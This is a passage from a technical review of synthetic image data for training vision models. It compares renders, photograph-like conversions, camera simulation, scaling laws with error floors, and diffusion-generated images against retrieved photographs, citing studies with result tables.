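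Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI*, looked at dataset size, realism and diversity together. Their photographs show plastic plates with six wells, each holding a layer of stained cells in which a virus has left small round marks called plaques. A network had to outline both the wells and the plaques. The team rendered the plates at three levels of realism and made sets of 100 and 1,000 images at each level. They then tested on real photographs, with these results in mAP@50:

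| Training images | Number | Wells | Plaques |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-realism renders | 100 | 91.7 | 25.9 |
| High-realism renders | 1,000 | 95.6 | 22.8 |
| Medium-realism renders | 100 | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| Medium-realism renders | 1,000 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Low-realism renders | 100 | 43.6 | 6.9 |
| Low-realism renders | 1,000 | 54.1 | 5.7 |
| Photographs | 100 | 98.2 | 37.4 |

The level of realism affected the score far more than using ten times as many images, which lowered it in three of the six comparisons. But on wells, the medium-realism renders did worse than the crude ones, even though they were closer to the photographs by a standard statistical measure. Radoynova and colleagues noticed that the medium-realism renders had the most lifelike brightness gradients (the changes from one pixel to the next), and suggest that this helped with the small plaques. The gradients can't be the whole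 explanation, because among the sets of 100 the high-realism renders still scored higher on plaques.

The study doesn't show what diversity contributes, because the team measured it (as the unpredictability of each pixel across a dataset) but never changed it separately. In the small sets, diversity rose with realism, from 3.7 bits to 4.7 and then 5.4. The high-realism renders may have given better results because they looked more real, because they varied more, or both.

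### Renders turned into photograph-like images

A second program can make rendered images look like photographs without any change to the renderer. *CARLA2Real* (2024) presents a tool that does this for frames from the driving simulator CARLA, imitating the look of existing real datasets. The labels remain valid only if the program changes nothing but appearance. Lim and colleagues point to a common failure called semantic flipping, in which part of the picture turns into something different, such as a patch of sky becoming a tree, and its label is then wrong.

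In *BLURD* (2024), Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad used this technique for a controlled comparison. They rendered human heads from 3D models with chosen values for age, hairstyle, hair colour, camera angle and other properties. They then used Stable Diffusion to make a photograph-like version of each render from the render itself, the distance and direction of every surface, a coarse colour map and a text description. People rated the realism of the images from 1 to 5. The renders averaged 2.42, the photograph-like versions 3.98 and real celebrity photographs 4.70.

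The team trained networks to divide a face into its parts, using either the renders or the photograph-like versions of them, with the same outlines from the renderer as labels. They then tested the networks on real photographs that people had outlined by hand. The photograph-like images gave better results with no augmentation, with random crops and flips, and with added changes in brightness and hue. Ordinary augmentation was therefore not enough to make up for the unrealistic look of the renders.

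BLURD comes close to isolating the effect of appearance, but besides changing surfaces, Stable Diffusion can add details of skin, hair and backgrounds that it learned from its training photographs and that the 3D model never had. The experiment shows that the renders lacked something useful that was in those photographs, but not that a better renderer could have supplied it.

The result from Lim and colleagues is also weak evidence about renders alone, because their diffusion model had trained on photographs of the target districts. They trained it on pairs of real frames and their simulated twins, then used it to turn simulator output into realistic street images. A detector called DETR3D, trained on these images and no photographs of the target districts, reached 93.18% of the score it got when trained on real local images. Adding real images from other places raised its score above that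 of the detector trained on real local images. The method is useful for a company that already has recordings of a district and wants to get more labelled data from them.

### Cameras and file formats

A renderer works out how much light reaches the camera, but a real camera then does a good deal to that light before it saves a picture. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, asked which of these steps matter. They built a virtual copy of a laboratory in which a small robot car drives between cones, and changed one thing at a time:

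- the lighting, with one lamp or twenty
- reflections on the floor
- the number of rays per pixel, one or four
- the distortion from the lens
- random noise
- the way the sensor combines its red, green and blue readings
- exposure and white balance, the corrections for brightness and for the colour of the light

Researchers judged each change by comparing how a recognition program responded to the simulated images and to real ones. Changes that affected the whole image, such as a shift in colour, had far more effect than small local flaws. White balance and automatic exposure were important sources of such shifts, and many simulators leave them out. The virtual laboratory stayed the same while the researchers altered the camera, so those comparisons isolate the effect of appearance.

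Ljungqvist and colleagues, whose work Hofmeijer and colleagues review, found that detectors trained on real images differed from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine local details into whole objects. This also suggests that noise and rough edges are not the main problem, since we would expect them to cause larger differences in the early layers, which respond to such details.

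Kamangir and colleagues tested what happens when saving a renderer's output to a file discards information. They wanted to detect flowers and pods on cowpea, a legume, in images a rover took in fields at two California sites. Even detectors trained on photographs transferred poorly between the sites. A flower detector scored 76.3 mAP@50 under familiar conditions, but one trained on photographs from Davis scored 51.7 at Kearney.

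The team rendered 1,000 images for each task and saved every scene in two formats. A linear high-dynamic-range (HDR) file stores a number proportional to the amount of light at each pixel, over a very wide range. An ordinary 8-bit file has only 256 levels for each colour, so the program must set the exposure before saving, and everything above the top level becomes equally bright. If that exposure turns a sunlit petal completely white, the 8-bit file loses the petal's faint veins, and darkening the image later only makes the petal a uniform grey. The HDR file still contains the veins, so darkening it makes them visible again.

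They then imitated a camera by randomly varying exposure, white balance, noise, blur, sharpening and compression. In one version they set the ranges by hand. In the other, a search chose ranges that brought the renders statistically close to real images, for which it needed photographs but no labels. Detectors trained without any labelled photographs scored as follows on real images, in mAP@50 averaged over flowers and pods:

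| Format | Ranges set by hand | Ranges fitted to real images |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Linear HDR | 12.2 | 15.3 |

The scenes were identical, so content cannot explain the difference between the rows. The program computes the 8-bit file from the linear one, so by the data processing inequality the 8-bit file can only lose information about the scene, and here the lost information mattered. The team fitted the camera settings separately for each format, though, which may also contribute to the difference.

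The fitted 8-bit images were also statistically closer to the photographs than the fitted HDR images, with a distance of 1.22 against 2.72, but they produced worse detectors. This kind of statistical distance is therefore an unreliable way to choose between sets of renders.

The format had a large effect on flower detection when training included one labelled photograph, but no significant effect with five. For flowers at Kearney, a detector trained on fitted HDR renders and five local photographs scored 51.8, level with the detector trained on photographs from Davis. For pods, training on one local photograph alone gave a score of 8.9, and adding the renders raised it to 35.4.

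Kamangir and colleagues never varied the plants or surroundings in their renders, so their experiment does not establish their conclusion that the domain gap came from the camera rather than from what the scenes showed. Replacing untreated 8-bit renders with fitted HDR renders raised the flower score at Kearney from 2.6 to 22.8 without any labelled photographs, but that is still 28.9 points below the detector trained at Davis. The remaining gap could come from the shapes of the plants, the soil behind them, or camera effects that the search failed to reproduce.

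### From photographs to drawings

Models trained on photographs have a similar weakness when tested on other kinds of image. The caption-matching model CLIP was known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) suspected that this was because it had seen many sketches and paintings during training. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from such renditions. They then used the classifiers to sort a collection of about 200 million images, which yielded 57 million natural images with almost no renditions among them.

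They trained CLIP from scratch on this set and on two others of the same size. The table gives percentage accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without drawings and paintings in its training set, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. On most rendition tests in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, models trained only on natural images reached about 0.4 times the accuracy of those trained on random web images. This ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

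The team sorted images by whether they kept fine texture, so high-quality renders counted as natural, and the experiment does not test whether a model trained on photographs can recognise them. It also does not fully isolate the effect of appearance, because the drawings were not copies of particular photographs and may have shown different poses or scenes.

This result, like the drops in accuracy between collections of photographs, is evidence that not every failure of a render-trained model comes from its images being synthetic. The remedy is also similar. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, much as the cowpea detectors needed only a handful of photographs after training on renders.

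## Whether more synthetic images close the gap

Once a renderer or generator is running, making another million images takes only computing time. Whether they are worth making depends on why the model does badly on photographs. The synthetic images may contain what the model needs, mixed with a lot that is useless, or they may not contain it at all. How the error falls as the training set grows can help distinguish these cases.

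When a network trains on n photographs, its error often falls roughly as D·n^(−α), a power law with positive constants D and α. Each doubling of n multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−α). Suppose only one synthetic image in four teaches the network anything about photographs. Then n synthetic images do the work of n/4 photographs, and the error is

D·(n/4)^(−α) = 4^α · D·n^(−α)

This error is higher by a constant factor but still falls towards zero, and training on four times as many synthetic images would remove the difference. Suppose instead that 20% of real images show things that never appear in the synthetic set, and that the network gets half of these wrong. More synthetic images of the same kind will not correct those mistakes, so the error stays above 10%.

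### A power law with a floor

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, put both cases into one formula:

test error ≈ D·n^(−α) + C

Here n is the number of synthetic training images, α is the rate at which they reduce the error, and D sets how much of the error they can remove. C is the transfer floor, the error that remains however many images are added. If a task needs an error below 10% and C is 25%, making more images wastes money and the renderer's settings have to change.

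C describes what happens at dataset sizes that perhaps nobody has tried yet. For example, suppose two synthetic datasets both give a 40% error at 10,000 images. With n images, the first gives an error of 0.40·(n/10,000)^(−0.25), which has no floor, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.15·(n/10,000)^(−0.5), which has a floor of 25%.

| Synthetic images | Error without a floor | Error with a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
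| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 20,000 | 34% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 13% | 27% |

At 20,000 images, the two datasets differ by only two points, which is too little to measure reliably with 1,000 test photographs. At a million images, one dataset gives half the error of the other.

### Renders followed by a few photographs

Mikami and colleagues made their images with BlenderProc, a program that renders random scenes. They placed about ten objects in each room, drawn from a set of more than 170 3D models, with random lights, cameras, walls and floors. Most experiments used between 1,000 and 64,000 images. The program rendered ten images of every scene, so 64,000 images show only 6,400 different arrangements.

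They trained ResNets from scratch on the renders, then fine-tuned them (continued the training) on 1% of a collection of real photographs, which was about 12,000 images from ImageNet, 1,000 from COCO or 200 from ADE20K, whose scenes are labelled pixel by pixel. The formula fitted the errors on photographs well for most combinations of tasks. It still fitted when they increased the number of renders to 1.28 million.

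The floor, C, was lower for scenes with many objects than for scenes with one, and random lights and backgrounds also lowered it. Adding textured objects did not help, since the floor was lower with only 58 plain industrial parts than with the whole collection. Mikami and colleagues suspect that a network can identify textured objects by their surfaces and so never has to learn their shapes.

Larger networks also lowered the floor, C, which fell steadily from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 on the same renders. At least part of the floor therefore came from what the smaller networks failed to learn, so we can't treat C as a measure of the information missing from the images.

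More varied renders generally had a lower error floor C but also a lower α, so the error approached that floor more slowly. A varied dataset may therefore do worse than a less varied one when there are few images but better when there are many.

All these floors are floors after some real training. In the full version of the law, s is the number of photographs used for fine-tuning:

test error ≈ δ·(γ + n^(−α))·s^(−β)

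The floor is δγ·s^(−β), where s is the number of photographs, so it falls as photographs are added. For networks trained to classify renders and then ImageNet photographs, β was 0.322, so doubling the photographs lowered the floor by a fifth, and going from 2% of ImageNet to 64% lowered it by two thirds. The formula describes how much renders can help someone who also has photographs. It gives no floor for synthetic-only training because it is undefined when s is zero.

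The estimates of C also depend on how the curve was fitted. With a floor of 0.5, D = 0.5 with α = 0.4 gives almost the same curve as D = 1 with α = 0.5 over the range tested. Mikami and colleagues therefore fixed D at 0.48 in every experiment, which could bias the other two estimates. The general form of the law has held up reasonably well for language models, where *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) tried other formulas and found none substantially better.

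### Up to 64 million generated images

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how performance changes with the number of generated training images, without any fine-tuning on photographs. They trained classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on images from three text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Muse. They began with 1.3 million images, about the size of ImageNet, in each of 54 configurations, which varied the generator, the prompts and the guidance scale. The guidance scale controls how closely a picture must follow its prompt, and raising it makes objects easier to recognise but the pictures more alike.

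With Stable Diffusion alone, accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs ranged from 26% to 55%, depending on the settings. The lowest score came from bare class names with strong guidance, and the highest from weak guidance with prompts that included captions of ImageNet's training photographs. The best generated set was therefore based on the content of real photographs. Imagen reached 61.5% with the same kind of prompt.

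The team then varied the number of synthetic images. From 125,000 to 4 million images, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) fell as a power law, but more slowly than with real ImageNet photographs. Beyond about 4 million, the loss began to level off.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Stable Diffusion generated the synthetic images, with weak guidance for caption prompts and strong guidance for class-name prompts.

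| Training images | Photographs | Generated from captions | Generated from class names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3 | 22.5 | 20.6 |
| 250,000 | 45.1 | 29.5 | 21.6 |
| 500,000 | 55.7 | 36.7 | 23.4 |
| 1 million | 66.7 | 45.3 | 25.2 |
| 4 million | – | 52.7 | 25.8 |
| 16 million | – | 54.8 | 27.2 |
| 64 million | – | 55.0 | 26.9 |

It takes 500,000 captioned synthetic images to match 125,000 photographs and a million to match 250,000, a ratio of four to one in both cases. At that ratio, 2 million would have matched 500,000 photographs, but even 64 million fell slightly short. A study that stopped at a million synthetic images could have reported a constant ratio and missed the levelling off.

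Fan and colleagues suggest that the bend may be due to the size of the network, a ViT-B, rather than the images. With a larger network, ViT-L, the loss kept falling at roughly the same rate up to 8 million images, so the bend came a little later but didn't disappear. The training schedule may also have contributed, because the number of training steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of images, and so the network saw each image far fewer times at the largest sizes.

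In the last column, the same network on the same training schedule levelled off at about 27% with one set of Stable Diffusion images and at 55% with another. The lower plateau therefore came from the prompts and guidance, not from a limit on what the network could learn or the generator could produce. Tang and Jia's plateau at 12.8 million renders similarly depended on how they trained the network.

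Some of the remaining floor probably comes from classes that the generator cannot draw. Fan and colleagues measured the slope for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found that it was steeper when a classifier trained on photographs could recognise the generated images. The variety of images within a class made almost no difference, although the researchers warn that their measure of variety is noisy for single classes. Generated images scaled better than photographs for some classes, but accuracy stayed poor for others because the images showed the wrong thing. If a generator draws 100 of the 1,000 classes as something else, the classifier's overall error will stay close to 10% or higher.

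### When the test is not photographs

Models trained on generated images did better than models trained on photographs on two of the team's other tests. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. With a million training images each, the model trained on photographs scored 40.3% on ImageNet-R and the model trained on Stable Diffusion images scored 52.9%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the model trained on photographs scored 29.4% and the other scored 33.5%.

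These generated images came from 80 prompt templates, including several for drawings, cartoons or sketches. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so the generated set covered the tests better. The result shows that generated images can supply kinds of images that a real dataset has few of, but it doesn't show that they teach a network more about photographs. On ImageNet-A, a test of unusually difficult photographs, training on the million real images gave a score of 15.6%, compared with 5.1% for the generated ones.

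Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP, the caption-matching model, on up to 371 million web captions. They paired each caption either with its original image or with one that Stable Diffusion had made from it. Averaged over 15 classification tests, a model trained on 16 million generated images scored 33.9%, slightly better than the 31.4% for one trained on 4 million originals. It took 128 million generated images to beat 8 million originals, by 42.9% to 41.5%. Training on all 371 million generated images gave a score just below that of 16 million originals.

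The number of synthetic images needed to match one real image therefore rose from about four to more than twenty, but with CLIP the score was still improving at the largest size. This may be because CLIP has no fixed list of classes and its captions describe a very wide range of things. Combining real and synthetic images helped most when there were few captions. With a million captions, the average was 9.9% for real images alone and 16.5% for the combination. With 371 million, the combination was ahead by only 0.4 points.

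### Fewer images, much the same ceiling

Since 2023, researchers have found ways to get the same accuracy from far fewer generated images. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on an initial set until its accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving. They then generate new images and, at each step of removing noise, steer the picture towards one the classifier is unsure how to label. Early in training, this produced school buses in odd colours. Later, it produced buses with unusual shapes or seen from unusual angles.

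Each difficult image takes 1.8 times as long to make as an ordinary one, but in a controlled comparison 640,000 difficult images beat 13 million ordinary ones. Making the images too difficult lowered accuracy, probably because some no longer showed the right object.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' best network, trained on 9.1 million generated images, scored 55.1% on ImageNet's validation photographs. They give 54% as the earlier result for 64 million images generated from class names, and 82.6% for a network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Because they had used the validation photographs to decide when to add images, they also tested their network on ImageNet's training photographs, which it had never seen, and it scored 55.7%. Better selection therefore gave similar accuracy with about a seventh as many generated images, but the network still scored about 27 points below the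 one trained on photographs.

Newer generators have not narrowed the gap when prompted with class names alone. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on such images tended to get worse as the generators got newer, even though the pictures looked better and followed their prompts more closely. Object detectors showed the same pattern, scoring 20.2 on the stricter version of mAP when trained on photographs, 11.9 when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), and 3.1 when trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025). The newer generators produce a narrower range of pictures from a short prompt. Detailed captions restored much of the variety and improved accuracy, but someone has to supply them, and in this study they described real training photographs.

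Captions did little to improve fine texture, some of which is lost when these generators compress images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed photographs through the encoder and decoder of three generators, with no generation in between, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 73.0% to about 70%. When the classifiers could use only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to about 37%. The encoder of Flux, from 2024, was hardly better than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Producing more images with such a generator would not remove this loss, but at about three points it explains only a small part of the gap.

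Other recent results level off for less clear reasons. *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* (2025) added generated aerial images to a full set of real ones. Adding an equal number raised a detector's score from 52.8 to 54.4 mAP, but adding three times as many raised it only to 54.8. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026), which trained networks to recognise rare diseases from children's faces, accuracy typically peaked at 6,000 to 8,000 synthetic images and often fell at 10,000. The researchers had ranked the images and used the best ones first, so the later images were worse. The decline therefore does not show that accuracy would stop improving if image quality stayed constant.

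### Rendered images since 2021

Few comparable curves exist for renders. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) notes a shortage of systematic studies on how synthetic dataset size affects detection in real images. *SynGallery* (2026) uses renders of paintings to train a network to recognise individual artworks. The network's accuracy was still rising at the full 24,490 renders, so the curve can't be used to estimate where error would level off.

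The clearest improvement is in stereo matching, which estimates distance by finding the same point in a left and a right image. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) trained two versions of one network design, one on the rendered dataset SceneFlow alone and the other on 1.4 million synthetic pairs. SceneFlow has about 35,000 pairs, according to *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026). Neither version was fine-tuned on the real test collections, which included ETH3D and Middlebury. With the larger training set, the share of pixels matched more than one pixel from the correct position fell from 8.8% to 2.1% on ETH3D. On Middlebury, the share more than two pixels off fell from 10.1% to 6.8%.

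*WAFT-Stereo* (2026) trained on 7.7 million synthetic image pairs and made 61% fewer errors of more than half a pixel on ETH3D than the strongest earlier model not tuned to that test. It also used a different network, built on one already trained on photographs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra synthetic images.

These results show that a larger synthetic training set can reduce the error that remained with 35,000 pairs. The improvement may not be due to quantity alone, because the 1.4 million pairs came from six datasets with different scenes and styles. Training on another 1.4 million pairs rendered in SceneFlow's style would show how much of the improvement came from quantity and how much from variety.

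## Images from generative models compared with the photographs behind them

A new set of renders can show objects and scenes that no earlier set contained, which may be why the larger stereo datasets worked so well. A generator is limited to what it learned from existing images, so we can tell whether it adds anything only by comparing its output with relevant photographs retrieved from those same images, known as the retrieval baseline. Several early studies left out this comparison.

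### Early results close to those of photographs

For *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues trained Google's text-to-image model Imagen further on ImageNet's training photographs. They then generated 1.2 million images, matching ImageNet's number per class, and trained a ResNet-50 only on these. It recognised 69.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs, against 73.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the real photographs. Training on images from the best earlier generator had given 63.0%.

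The gap would probably be wider for most other users, because the team trained this generator on the photographs its images were replacing and chose its settings partly by how well the resulting classifiers did on the validation photographs. Stronger training methods also widened the gap. Across eleven other combinations of network and image size, classifiers trained on generated images alone scored between 6.2 and 8.4 points lower than those trained on photographs. Without the extra training on ImageNet, the images Imagen generated from short class names produced very poor classifiers, partly because one name can refer to several things.

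Adding generated images to the photographs also helped, up to a point. In a longer training run, a ResNet-50 scored 76.4% with photographs alone and 78.1% with 1.2 million generated images added. With 4.8 million added, the gain disappeared. With 10.8 million, the score fell to 73.7%. Photographs then made up only a tenth of the training set, so the network was mostly learning the generator's version of each class. Azizi and colleagues think a bias in the generator may be responsible, although with images of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising up to 10.8 million added images.

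Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, trained their main network without any photographs. A language model wrote 150 million captions, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew four images for each. Their method, SynCLR, trained the network to produce similar features for images that shared a caption and different features for images that did not. To test the features, they froze the network and trained a single layer, called a linear probe, on labelled photographs to predict class names from its features.

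SynCLR scored 80.7% on ImageNet, against 80.2% for a CLIP network of similar size that OpenAI had trained on 400 million real images. On a test of recognising aircraft models, SynCLR scored 81.7% and CLIP scored 59.5%. A larger network trained on the 2 billion images of LAION-2B scored 71.7% on the aircraft test, while SynCLR with a network of that size scored 85.6%. This was surprising because Stable Diffusion, which generated SynCLR's training images, had itself been trained on LAION-2B. By the data processing inequality, its images could not contain more information about aircraft than LAION-2B did, yet the network trained on them seemed to learn more about aircraft.

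### Targeted images against general ones

Geng and colleagues pointed out that SynCLR's images differed from the real ones in two ways at once. They were generated, and they were targeted at the tests, while the real images were a general sample of the web. Tian and colleagues had built their list of subjects from the class names of the test collections, including the aircraft models, and had drawn more captions about aircraft, cars, flowers and food than about most other subjects. They mention this as a likely reason for the high scores on aircraft and cars and count it as an advantage of synthetic data, though photographs can also be selected to suit a test.

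Other runs by Tian and colleagues give an idea of how much the targeting mattered. They trained CLIP on generated images twice, once with captions from a LAION collection of 400 million images and once with their own targeted captions. The table compares the linear-probe accuracy of both, in per cent, with that of a CLIP trained on LAION's real images.

| Images | Captions | ImageNet | Average of nine other collections |
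|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Web | 78.9 | 86.3 |
| Generated | Web | 76.6 | 84.9 |
| Generated | Targeted | 78.3 | 87.7 |

With web captions, the generated images did slightly worse than the real ones on both measures. Changing the captions alone put the generated images ahead on the nine other collections, eight of which had supplied names for the list of subjects. The learning method also helped, as SynCLR scored 2.4 points higher than CLIP on ImageNet when both used the same targeted images. On six collections whose classes were not on the list, SynCLR scored lower than OpenAI's CLIP, with 77.6% against 78.9% for the smaller network and 78.4% against 82.7% for the larger.

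Linear-probe scores also overstate what the generated images taught, because the probe itself learns from labelled photographs. CLIP can classify images without a probe by choosing the class name that best matches each image, which is called zero-shot classification. The CLIP trained on targeted generated images scored 78.3% on ImageNet with a probe but 44.4% zero-shot. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) reports a zero-shot score of 68.3% for a CLIP trained on 400 million real images, about ten points below the probe score in the table. The CLIP trained on generated images had learned useful features, but it relied much more than the one trained on real images on labelled photographs to connect those features with class names.

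Singh and colleagues found a similar contrast between kinds of training. A ViT-B trained as an ordinary classifier on 16 million generated images scored 51.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.8% for one trained on 1.2 million photographs. They also changed the test photographs by at most one part in 255 per pixel, in the direction most likely to make each network misclassify them. The network trained on photographs kept 36% of its accuracy, and the one trained on generated images kept 17%.

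### Retrieving the original photographs

Geng and colleagues targeted both the synthetic and the real images to the task, to separate the effect of the generator from the effect of targeting. They took a CLIP network already trained on LAION-2B and trained it further on images for one of five tasks: recognising ImageNet's classes, textures, aircraft models, car models or flowers.

To make the generated set, the team used a language model to write captions that mentioned each class and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn those captions into images. For the retrieved set, they searched LAION-2B for images whose captions contained the class name. Captions seldom name some classes, such as a "lined" texture, so the team also tried using CLIP to find images whose content or caption was close to a description of the class. They removed retrieved images that duplicated test photographs. From both sets,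 they kept the 30% of images in each class that CLIP rated as the best match for the class name.

The search through 2 billion images found only 139,000 usable pictures of the aircraft. The table shows linear-probe accuracy in per cent after training on different numbers of images.

| Images used for further training | Number | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9 |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7 |
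| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7 |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7 |

Generated images improved accuracy about a fifth as much as the same number of retrieved photographs. Matching the improvement from 15,000 photographs took 33 times as many generated images, and Geng and colleagues estimate that at this ratio, matching all 139,000 would take nearly 5 million. The trend in the table suggests an even higher number, because accuracy rose by about two points each time the generated set doubled. If that trend continued, gaining the remaining 11 points would take more than five further doublings, or roughly 20 million images.

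Generated images helped most on the aircraft task. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more lowered it. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, training on generated images could lower zero-shot accuracy, while retrieved photographs raised it or left it unchanged. Generated images did not beat an equal number of retrieved photographs on any of the five tasks.

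Adding generated aircraft images to the 139,000 retrieved ones lowered accuracy considerably. Azizi and colleagues had found that adding generated images helped, but they had trained their generator on photographs from the target collection, so its images probably matched the classes better.

This experiment is better evidence than most on whether synthetic images can match photographs one for one. The retrieved photographs came from the web, so they lacked the advantage that ImageNet's training photographs have on an ImageNet test, which is drawn from the same collection. However, the experiment covered only one family of generators, Stable Diffusion. Images from all three versions tested (1.1, 1.3 and 1.5) were less effective for training than the retrieved photographs, and no other modern text-to-image model had public training data to search at the time. The experiment also started from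 a network already trained on LAION-2B, so it does not show how well either set would train a network from scratch.

Geng and colleagues describe two earlier studies that trained networks from scratch. One added either retrieved or generated images to a set of labelled photographs. When there were few photographs, retrieved images helped more, even if the generator had received extra training on the task. With all of ImageNet, the two helped equally. The other study found the opposite for medical images. A network trained on the output of Stable Diffusion beat one trained on images retrieved from LAION, but that version of Stable Diffusion had received extra training on real medical images that could not have been retrieved from LAION.

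### Artefacts and wrong content

Generated aircraft often have the wrong parts. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear, but Stable Diffusion often drew other arrangements. Geng and colleagues compared 15,000 retrieved photographs with 500,000 generated images as training data. Accuracy was about the same with a linear probe, but zero-shot accuracy was 39.5% with the photographs and 28.9% with the generated images. They think the wrong parts explain why the two tests gave different results. Images that look roughly like aircraft can prepare a network to detect engines and wheels, but they can't teach it which arrangement belongs to which model.

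The generated pictures also had artefacts, such as blurred edges. To find out how much of the damage these caused, the team added noise to each retrieved photograph and had the generator, Stable Diffusion, remove it, as it does when it makes a new picture. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the amount of noise. A little noise gives the same aircraft with some of the generator's blur, while more noise makes the generator redraw more of the picture.

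On aircraft, accuracy fell at every noise level tested, so artefacts do some harm. On ImageNet, whose classes are broader, accuracy did not fall significantly until the noise level reached 0.5. At that level, the aircraft pictures had heavy artefacts but mostly kept the right engines and wheels, and training on them still worked clearly better than training on fully generated images. Artefacts therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and much of the rest must come from what the generated images show.

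At noise levels of 0.6 and above, some of the engines and wheels were destroyed too, yet the altered photographs of aircraft still made better training data than generated images. Geng and colleagues suggest that the altered photographs kept the overall composition of the originals. Raising the noise level increases the artefacts and changes the content at the same time, so the test can't separate precisely how much each contributes to the gap.

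### Newer generators, worse training data

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured how much worse generated images became for training as generators improved. They picked 200 ImageNet classes and had each of thirteen generators make 500 images per class from the class name alone. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's 100,000 images and tested it on ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the generators.

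| Training images | Year | Photographs | New images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The decline is not perfectly steady, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the earlier XL version, but the oldest generator gave the best training images and one of the newest gave the worst. In a smaller test that labelled every pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 75.2% after training on photographs, 49.3% after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6% after training on images from Qwen-Image. The real training and test photographs both came from ImageNet, which may exaggerate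 the gap between photographs and synthetic images but does not affect the comparison between generators.

The same-source score, measured on new generated images, was a poor guide to choosing a generator. The three training sets with the highest same-source scores, all above 97.5%, led to scores of 15% or less on photographs. Odunlami and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two scores, but for each generator they compared different networks trained on its images, whereas here the same network is trained on different sets of images. A high same-source score may mean only that the generator produces similar images of each class, which makes both the training set and the test easy.

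A short prompt such as "goldfish" leaves most of the picture to the generator, including the object's position, the background and the lighting. Newer generators often produce a sharp, centred object in front of a blurred or plain background. Each such picture fits the prompt, but 500 of them show little of how goldfish appear in ordinary photographs.

### Shape, texture and variety

Adamkiewicz and colleagues then tried to find out which properties of the images caused the gap between training on photographs and training on generated images. The gap should shrink if they removed such a property from both sets of images, and grow if they left little else for a network to use.

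To test shape, they used another network to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera and trained classifiers on these depth maps, which contain no colour or texture. To test texture, they trained a classifier that sees only 9-by-9-pixel patches and so can't see an object's shape. For every generator, the gap was much smaller on depth maps than on small patches. It was also smaller on depth maps than on ordinary images, which suggests that the generated textures were misleading the classifiers.

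Results for filtered images showed a similar pattern. One filter kept only gradual changes across the picture, such as broad areas of light and shade, and the other kept only fine detail, such as fur or sharp edges. The results closely followed those for ordinary images when only gradual changes were kept, but the gap was larger with fine detail alone.

The generators' compression step causes some of this loss of detail, but only a small part of the overall gap. It hardly affects gradual changes. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression, accuracy on them fell from 64.5% to 63.1%.

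Lack of variety is a more likely cause of the rest. Besides coverage, the team measured density, which counts how many generated images lie close to each photograph in a network's feature space. Many of the weaker sets had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around a few kinds of photograph and missed others. Stable Diffusion XL and two other generators scored low on both, which suggests that many of their images were unlike any of the photographs. Some of Stable Diffusion XL's images, for example, looked more like artwork.

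A classifier trained on photographs recognised the generated images fairly well, but classifiers trained on generated images did poorly on photographs. Most of the individual generated images were therefore recognisable, but the sets lacked examples of the less typical ways objects appear.

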